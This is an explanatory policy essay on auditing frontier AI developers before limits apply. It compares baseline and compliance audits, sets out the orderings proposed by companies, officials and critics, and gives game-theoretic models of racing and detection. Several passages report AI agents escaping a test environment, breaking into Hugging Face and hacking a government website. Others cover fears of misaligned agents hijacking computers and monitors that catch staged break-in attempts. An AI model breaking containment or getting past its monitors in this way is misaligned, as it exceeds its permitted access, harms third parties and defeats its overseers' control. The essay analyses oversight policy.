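# Auditing frontier AI developers before limits apply: the order of external oversight and the incentives that stall it

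## What a pre-commitment audit is and why order matters

A pre-commitment audit is an outside examination of an AI company's safety claims and practices that the company accepts before any limit on its work takes effect, or before its rivals make matching pledges. The idea became central to AI policy in 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both said that the industry might have to pace itself by slowing gains in its models' capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work could keep up. A company gains little from obeying a slowdown that nobody can check, but that alone doesn't mean the checking has to come first. Companies, officials and critics disagree about whether outsiders should inspect developers before there is a limit to enforce, or whether the limit should come now and the inspections when inspectors are ready.

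The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train models at or near the most capable level of the day. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of general tests. California's SB 53, the first US state law aimed directly at frontier developers, instead sets a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). That threshold would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026, which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that December had used fewer operations, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

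An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators usually give the model a series of questions or staged situations and analyse its responses. The results may lead the developer to add safeguards or postpone a release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days. SecureBio cut back its plans and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, although a voluntary standard adopted by several evaluation groups puts the time often needed at twenty business days or more.

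An audit is wider in scope, with the auditor using non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, has done part of what an audit would involve. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on its models' risks, including a section that argued about the danger of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 were to automate research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and gave its own opinion. It then updated the review to cover changes Anthropic planned to make, and committed to publishing another update if the final public text differed from those planned changes in ways that mattered. METR's review verified one claim in one report, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its information security, its use of unreleased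 models and how its managers make safety decisions.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who stays at the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), compares the role in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to that of the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. It adds that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

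### Baseline audits and compliance audits

Suppose auditors examine a company in January and a limit on training starts in June. The January examination is a baseline audit, which records where the company stands before any limit exists. The auditors can certify which released and unreleased models the company had, how much computing power went into them, and whether the safety procedures in its published policies were operating in practice. They can also hold the company to promises it has already made, but they cannot certify that it will keep a rule nobody has written yet, or that January's findings still hold in June. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust their models and the surrounding software. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it stays valid, and to lapse when those conditions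 fail.

Five months is a long time at Anthropic's pace of development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

In a compliance audit, which takes place after June, auditors check whether the company is keeping the limit. If the limit is a fixed ceiling, such as a cap on the computing power used in any one training run, they need a complete record of the runs since June and hardly need January's findings. If the limit is relative to January's level, they need a reliable January figure. Suppose a company may raise the computing power it uses for automated AI research by 20 per cent over its January level. If it actually used 100 units in January, it may use 120. But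 if it claims to have used 150 and nobody checked the figure in January, it can use 180, and an auditor who arrives in July will find it in full compliance. Without an earlier record, that auditor also can't easily tell whether the company rushed to finish a large training run in May, before the rule applied.

The usefulness of a baseline depends a lot on what kind of limit follows. Nobody may know that when the baseline audit takes place, so the auditors may have to guess what to measure.

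The closest thing to a baseline audit so far is probably the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, between 16 February and 16 March. Because the window was the same for all four, the results describe the rival companies over the same period. But METR set out to assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions, not to record the quantities on which a later limit on training might depend.

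### The possible orders

Scrutiny and limits can come in four arrangements: audit first, limits first, both at once, or neither.

One reason to audit first is that choosing a sensible limit requires knowing the facts, as a dispute in December 2026 showed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a common speed limit for the industry based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Kaplan replied, in the post that ITHome summarised, that later stages of training can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing this number. On Anthropic's internal capability index, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 with a loss of 0.876, so Pachocki's limit would have applied to the weaker model first. Outsiders could follow the argument only because both companies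 had released training data that developers normally keep private. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues more generally that governments need institutions able to evaluate frontier AI in order to judge whether changing risks warrant further safeguards.

The other argument for auditing first is that auditors need practice before there are limits to check. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-step scale of confidence and consider the top two steps not yet feasible. If a strict limit took effect tomorrow, few people could check compliance. The obvious weakness of auditing first is that a company can admit auditors, receive a critical report and carry on as before.

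Putting limits first avoids delay while the risk grows. The best argument for this order is Amodei's fear that within six to twelve months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. On that timetable, spending a year building up an auditing profession would take too long. Amodei does not draw this conclusion. He regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise of restraint, though he adds that the steps of his plan need not come strictly in order.

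Governments can act quickly without audits. In the early summer of 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, and then forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these restrictions as coming with few rules and little transparency. At least in this instance, imposing limits before audits meant that the companies had no published standard to meet and outsiders could not tell whether officials had set the limits in the right place.

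A September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) proposes introducing limits and audits together. Its signers call on all frontier laboratories to set up a pacing framework immediately, one that the laboratories negotiate jointly and that third parties can verify. Under this approach, no laboratory has to go first. Auditing takes money and time, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones may put themselves at a disadvantage while the public stays exposed to the weakest. Auditors would also know from the start what to measure. However, rivals must agree on both the limit and the inspection before either can begin, and such negotiations are seldom quick.

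US federal policy began the year with roughly neither audits nor limits, under an administration that encouraged companies to police themselves. One argument for this approach is that evaluation is an immature science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR how hard it is to draw conclusions from a test beyond the specific setting in which it took place, so it is reasonable to worry about basing law on such results. Many in the industry also believe that an American slowdown would give China an advantage. The record of earlier self-policing counts against this approach, and it is now long enough to examine.

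### From a voluntary promise to the centre of policy

Outside testing entered AI policy through the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The first of the eight commitments was to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the companies promised to draw on independent experts for major public releases. They meant the pledges to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so in that sense the 2023 plan already put testing before law.

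The plan gave no one the job of checking whether companies kept their pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues, broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 54 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 per cent and Apple lowest at 13. On protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores measure disclosure rather than conduct, a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have kept their pledges without disclosing it, but the public had no way to tell them from companies that had done nothing. Nobody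 ever formally revoked the pledges, though the Biden administration's executive order on AI was later rescinded.

The 2023 pledges included outside testing but no limits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies from the United States, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company would set its own thresholds and had only to explain how, if at all, external parties were involved, so the limits were subject to hardly any outside check.

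Leading developers did publish such frameworks, and METR was still comparing their contents in December 2025. It is less clear how firmly a framework binds the developer that wrote it. Anthropic's September 2023 policy, which predates Seoul and served as a model for others, promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* showed that the policy then in force lacked the detailed warning-sign tests for the fourth level that the original had promised. Anthropic answered that it had set out capability thresholds for that level, and that an October 2024 revision had superseded the 2023 text. Both replies may be fair, but they also confirm that Anthropic could change its own promise.

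A run of incidents with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, brought back outside scrutiny in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other admissions followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that in his view showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

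A week after the Hugging Face disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,000 had signed on the first day, and the blogger Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324. They included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google. The signers argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society may then need to buy time, but competition discourages each company and each country from slowing alone, and the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

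The signers wanted the option of slowing down later, with the support of a third party, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and spoke to Nolan. They did not ask for a pause. They therefore put the means of control before any decision to use it. They did not use the word "audit" in their statement, and they left open who should build the tools. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

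*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter in statements to CNN. By the end of September, Amodei had published a three-step plan that began with embedded evaluators, and six companies had signed a White House accord pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge was voluntary, like the promises of 2023, but OpenAI later offered access that the companies had not promised then. In November it named four outside organisations to assess its work and said that, depending on the task, they could see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, and could talk to the researchers and engineers responsible.

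## The orders that companies, officials and critics propose

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 orders its three steps by how many parties must agree to them. A company can take the first step, admitting embedded evaluators, on its own. In the second, all frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, although some of that coordination may be unlawful without government support. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach terms with authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which it would take whether or not its rivals did, and he asked governments to require the same of them.

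Evaluators come first in his order because they would already be working inside the companies, able to verify a limit if companies later agreed on one. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. This is compatible with his remark that the steps need not come strictly in order. The US government could open talks with China before any evaluators had started work, but it would struggle to show that American companies were complying with whatever it signed. The drawback of such a loose order is that no finding by the evaluators has to trigger the second step.

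Amodei also wants evaluators to confirm that companies use the extra time well. He saw little sense in the pause that others called for in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He likens studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them, before they reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. A company could defeat the purpose of a speed limit by slowing its training without moving anyone to safety work, and an outsider would have trouble noticing.

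Three months earlier Anthropic had proposed the opposite order. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the company's June framework for federal law, in which the rules come first and developers then have six months to hire an independent evaluator. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Hugging Face break-in became public between the two documents. Amodei gives two reasons for wanting a slowdown, the break-in and the speed at which AI now helps to build AI, and both left little time to wait for Congress.

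### A draft law and two voluntary waits

Amodei returned to legislation on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build more capable successors), and pacing. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises them point by point. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not only before releasing it. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would look for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could then block training and internal use as well as sale. Under the pacing principle, it would also stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain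 capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. If Congress passed all five principles at once, scrutiny and limits would begin at the same time.

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, because it gives people time to study a model before it shapes another one.

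Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year to build on one another, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days, with an exemption for safety work, and that rule would allow 26. Training time would lower all these numbers. But a wait wouldn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, or how much research a model does once its wait is over. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, argues in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that the waits are too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A law would also have to define a new model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it isn't obvious whether each should start a new wait.

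Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, that the company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, and that it will wait longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart in their progress.

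Anthropic has imposed a limit on itself with no published check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. The same critic found that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, lists the delay among the risks to investors and puts it at more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal penalties, so he accepts that the schedule changed in some way. The METR staff now working at Anthropic could presumably settle the matter if someone showed them the earlier schedule, which would serve as a small baseline.

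Other critics doubt the people who would carry out the plan. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but expects Anthropic to oppose any strong bill that contains them, because its lobbyists circulated a much weaker draft in October. He says this would be easy to test by writing the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it.

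### Commitments and endorsements from rivals

Amodei's September essay drew quick support from his competitors, though not all of them promised to act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that evaluators with employee-like access were a great idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to the Indian Express. A day later he added that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to start. He hoped that each would propose its own approach and that shared standards would emerge from comparing them. This order is looser than Amodei's, since rules would follow from what companies had already tried. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors suggest that Altman was serious about access.

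Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right", an endorsement that doesn't commit him to any action. He also recirculated an idea from a July interview, which Sharma (2026) summarises in *From AI race to AI brakes*: developers would give competitors early access to their models so that rivals could look for security risks before release. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors and said he wanted mechanisms to put the proposals into practice. His reply was also an endorsement, but he announced a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models at the same time.

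Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called Amodei's direction correct but said the details needed work. He had published his own plan in July, with the most explicit sequence of any from a company leader. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* describes the steps. A new American standards body, under federal oversight, would develop tests for frontier models. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* adds that industry would fund the body, which could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

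Hassabis would in effect try out the tests before giving them legal force. This partly answers the worry that evaluation is too immature to support a law. But it leaves the length of the voluntary stage open, so a company that opposed a compulsory test could delay it by continuing to find faults in the trial version. Testing shortly before release also leaves earlier risks unaddressed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to models in public use, because the evaluators wanted to measure their full hacking ability. A test 30 days before release might not have covered them in time. Amodei's November principles would, because they apply to training and internal use.

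### The White House accord and the gap in January

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
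2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them and see that the company acts.

None of the four layers restricts what a company may train or release, so the accord is an audit-first plan with no limits yet planned, although the signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and suggested that about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise. Amodei, appearing with him that day, said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

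The one-page text has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, how to test, whether to publish the results, or what a board must do about a serious finding, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that there is also no common auditor or single testing method. The companies agreed instead to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on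 Thursday*, the companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

An auditor could thus spend January inside a company that has not yet decided what its controls must achieve. Under the accord, the auditor must judge whether controls are "operating as intended", which requires a written statement of what they are intended to do. Part of this exists already in the company's published safety policy and the roadmap it announced in December, and the auditor can compare the company's practice with both. The auditor can also record facts that require no standard: which monitoring systems cover which models, including unreleased ones; how much of the agents' activity the company logs; and how often staff follow up on alerts.

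The auditor can also test the controls directly. Suppose it stages 200 attempts by an AI agent to enter an off-limits system, and the company's monitor catches 150. That detection rate of 75 per cent will still be useful in February, but in January the auditor cannot say whether it is high enough, because the company has not yet set a minimum. The company will already know its score when it chooses one, and it will pass if it chooses 70 per cent but fail if it chooses 90.

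The auditor can easily remedy that weakness in the order of the deadlines by giving its January results to the board committee in writing before management sets the standard. The directors would then see both numbers and could ask how the result affected the standard. Measuring early may also lead to better standards, since a company that learns it misses a quarter of staged break-ins might improve its monitor before it settles on a minimum. An auditor can also point out that nobody can check a rule about reviewing serious alerts promptly until "serious" and "promptly" are defined. It probably shouldn't draft the rule itself, because it would then be auditing its own work in February.

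Time is the more difficult constraint. January 2027 has 19 working days, excluding US public holidays, and proper testing often takes 20 or more, according to the evaluators' own voluntary standard. An auditor hired on December 31 also needs equipment, security clearance and some knowledge of where the company keeps its records. A board committee that meets on January 31 will be reviewing compliance with standards that are hours old, and it may have only a partial report to work from.

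### Stopping first

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had written rules and procedures for reviewing models, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A separate ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

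In Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders argues that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes instead of merely easing off. The bill's pause would also give companies a reason to help the agency open, because each month without a working agency would delay their progress by a month. While development continues, companies lose nothing if auditors take years to learn their trade or if the tests stay in a trial stage. Sanders's office adds that companies had said they would pause if their technology outran its safeguards, but had taken no meaningful steps to back this up. His office said this before Anthropic's six-week delay, but Anthropic chose the timing of that delay, and it would be unlikely to satisfy him.

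Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, make a more technical case for stopping. Common Dreams reports that they argue scientists cannot yet reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future, so approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerously with official approval. This is a serious objection to any plan in which auditors come first, because a reassuring audit would be worse than none if the auditor could not detect the danger. The objection also applies to the bill, because its pause ends when the agency has a review process, and officials would then approve models one at a time with whatever tests exist.

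The permanent ban also requires measurement. Its sponsors define superintelligence partly as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and they include any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Someone has to decide when a model that outperforms people at some tasks and fails at others meets that definition.

The sponsors want the new agency to monitor the pause, but the agency would not exist on the first day. Until it did, enforcement would probably rest on the criminal penalties and on employees willing to report a breach. Employees could spot a breach of a complete halt more easily than a breach of a speed limit, because they would not need to calculate whether a large training run exceeded an allowance. Some employees of AI developers supported the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team and a Google DeepMind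 software engineer.

Advocates of an international pause also put limits first, but on a larger scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances in capability until development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe, while people keep access to current, safe applications. In the autumn, a public campaign called Team Human began demanding an international agreement to slow AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

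Amodei replies that stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that it would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would postpone great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The argument about authoritarian states is stronger against a pause in one country than against a treaty that includes its rivals. Sanders and Casar anticipate it by directing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but their domestic pause would not wait for either. Feasibility is the harder objection for them to answer, because in September Congress was struggling to agree on much milder rules.

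### Leaving it to the companies

Trump accepts the auditors but rejects the slowdown, which he answered with "whoever wins AI wins" when Amodei proposed it in September (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). He defended the accord by telling reporters that companies will behave and police each other because they have so much to lose if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). National Law Review makes a more careful argument for leaving technical choices to the industry, though the argument supports flexible rules at least as well as it supports having no rules. Developers know things about their models that regulators do not, and a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may be out of date within months, whereas a duty to have effective controls and independent tests would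 stay useful longer.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI adviser, opposes even light obligations. In the spring he reportedly called the president to warn that an order on government access to new models would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that Trump signed the order anyway on 2 June, and that it is voluntary and allows access for up to 30 days before release. An early draft had allowed 90 days, and the companies had pushed for 14.

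Sacks replies to Amodei that if the companies think superintelligence is too dangerous, they can agree not to build it. Demanding their preferred regulations in return looks to him like blackmail. He has a point, since OpenAI stopped training its Astra model for a little over two weeks and Anthropic has delayed its next model, without any law requiring it. But each company decided when to stop and for how long, and neither could make a rival do the same.

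Trump relies on what companies stand to lose, but a company can lose no more than it is worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with a new law, but he says liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), because the incentives are not aligned. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, welcomed the June order as a step in the right direction and added that the government must be able to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Within weeks the administration had used export controls to do roughly that to Anthropic, so it evidently does not rely entirely on companies to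 police themselves.

Hassabis, Sanders and Casar, and Scher and colleagues each name a condition that would move their plan from its first stage to its second. In the other plans, the timing depends on the calendar, Congress or the companies.

| Plan | First step | Next step | Trigger for the next step | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Companies admit embedded evaluators | Common standards and limits among developers in democracies, then talks with authoritarian states | None fixed, and steps may overlap | Each company at first, governments later |
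| Amodei, November | Congress requires risk assessments, tests, evaluators and a 60 to 90 day wait | Government blocks models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards | A model reaches a capability threshold | Government agencies, helped by licensed testers |
| Hassabis, July | Developers submit models voluntarily, 30 days before release | Passing the tests becomes a condition of deployment in the US | The tests prove effective and robust | Standards body under federal oversight |
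| White House accord | Companies form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December | Minimum internal standards by 31 January, possibly a law later | A calendar date for the standards, none for a law | Company boards |
| Sanders and Casar | Advanced AI development stops | Government approves systems before deployment | A new agency has rules and a review process | The new agency, backed by criminal penalties |
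| Scher and colleagues | Countries halt dangerous advances in capability | Development resumes | It can proceed without catastrophic risk | The countries that sign |
| Sacks | Companies agree not to build superintelligence | None | None | The companies themselves |

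## Why no developer wants to move first

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Even if both men were sincere, their companies could still race each other, as an example with made-up numbers shows.

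Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to pace or race. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 3, which stands for good profits at low risk. If both race, each gets 1, because a disaster is more likely. If only one races, it takes the lead and gets 4, while the other loses its customers and gets 0.

A doesn't know what B will do, but racing is better for A either way. If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they would each have gotten 3 by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises to pace doesn't help, because each company does better by breaking its promise whether or not it expects the other to keep its word.

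### How audits change the game

Now suppose that both companies agree to pace and admit auditors, who catch a cheat with probability q before it can profit. Both companies then race, and the cheat gets 1. A company that cheats on a pacing rival gets 4 if it escapes and 1 if it doesn't, so on average it gets

4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q.

A developer that keeps the agreement to pace gets a payoff of 3. Cheating raises the payoff to 4 if the auditors miss it and lowers it to 1 if they catch it, so pacing is at least as good as cheating once q, the probability that they catch a cheat, reaches 1/3. The auditors can therefore miss two cheats in three without making cheating the better choice.

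In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gets a similar figure from a model of two rival countries with different payoffs, where a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. This protection is weak, since a country that cheated anyway would escape detection 68 per cent of the time. It works only if both countries calculate their payoffs and believe the auditors' detection rate.

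| A's choice | A's payoff if B paces | A's payoff if B races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race, without audits | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with audits that catch half of all cheats | 2.5 | 1 |

Audits change only the middle column. If A expects B to race, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing, so it remains stable for both to race, even with excellent auditors. The game now has two stable outcomes, and the players rely on trust to reach the better one. This game is usually called the stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can leave and catch a hare alone.

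How much trust does A need? Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will pace. Pacing gives A an average of 3p. Racing gives it p(4 − 3q) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 3p − 3pq + 1. Pacing is therefore at least as good when 3pq is 1 or more, or

p ≥ 1/(3q).

If auditors catch half of all cheats, A should pace only if it thinks B is at least 2/3 likely to pace too. If they catch a third of cheats (q = 1/3), which is just enough to deter cheating, A should pace only if it is certain that B will. Even if auditors catch every cheat, A must still think B is at least 1/3 likely to pace.

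These figures assume that a company that paces while its rival cheats gets a payoff of 0 even when the auditors catch the rival, because the company has already fallen too far behind. In Gan's model, the company can instead restart and get the same payoff as if both had raced from the beginning. The trust required then falls to (1 − q)/(2q), which is 1/2 when auditors catch half of all cheats. Being able to restart quickly thus makes pacing less risky, although the same preparations would also help a company to cheat.

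### When only one company admits auditors

If A admits auditors and B refuses, the auditors might catch A cheating, but they can't catch B. If A paces, B still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pacing. A can work this out, so A races too. Both get 1, as before, but A has also spent money and staff time on the audit and perhaps exposed secrets. If these losses amount to c, A ends up with 1 − c.

A gains from admitting auditors first only if B reciprocates. Let r be the chance that B responds by admitting auditors too and both companies then pace. A's expected gain is 2r − c, where c is A's loss from being audited, so if c is 0.2, moving first is worthwhile when r is above 10 per cent. Pacing first is riskier. A gives up a payoff of 1 from racing and gets 3 if B follows or 0 if B doesn't, so the chance that B follows must be at least a third. This may be why Amodei committed Anthropic to evaluators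 unconditionally but not to a general slowdown, although the company has since delayed one training run on its own.

Altman's quick promise to match the evaluators is encouraging, but r also depends on both companies pacing afterwards, which is the bigger sacrifice. A company that expects its rival to stop may also prefer to go second. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* finds that faster detection can make this worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may wait to find out before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, speeding up detection can at first destroy an arrangement in which both firms stop early, and restore it only once detection is faster still.

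Some experimental evidence suggests that people answer restraint with restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a two-person race in which unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, though the statistical support for this was weaker. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses, after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses. Players also risked only their own setback, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. It would be a stretch to infer company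 strategy from such a game, but the results give a first mover some hope that rivals would reciprocate.

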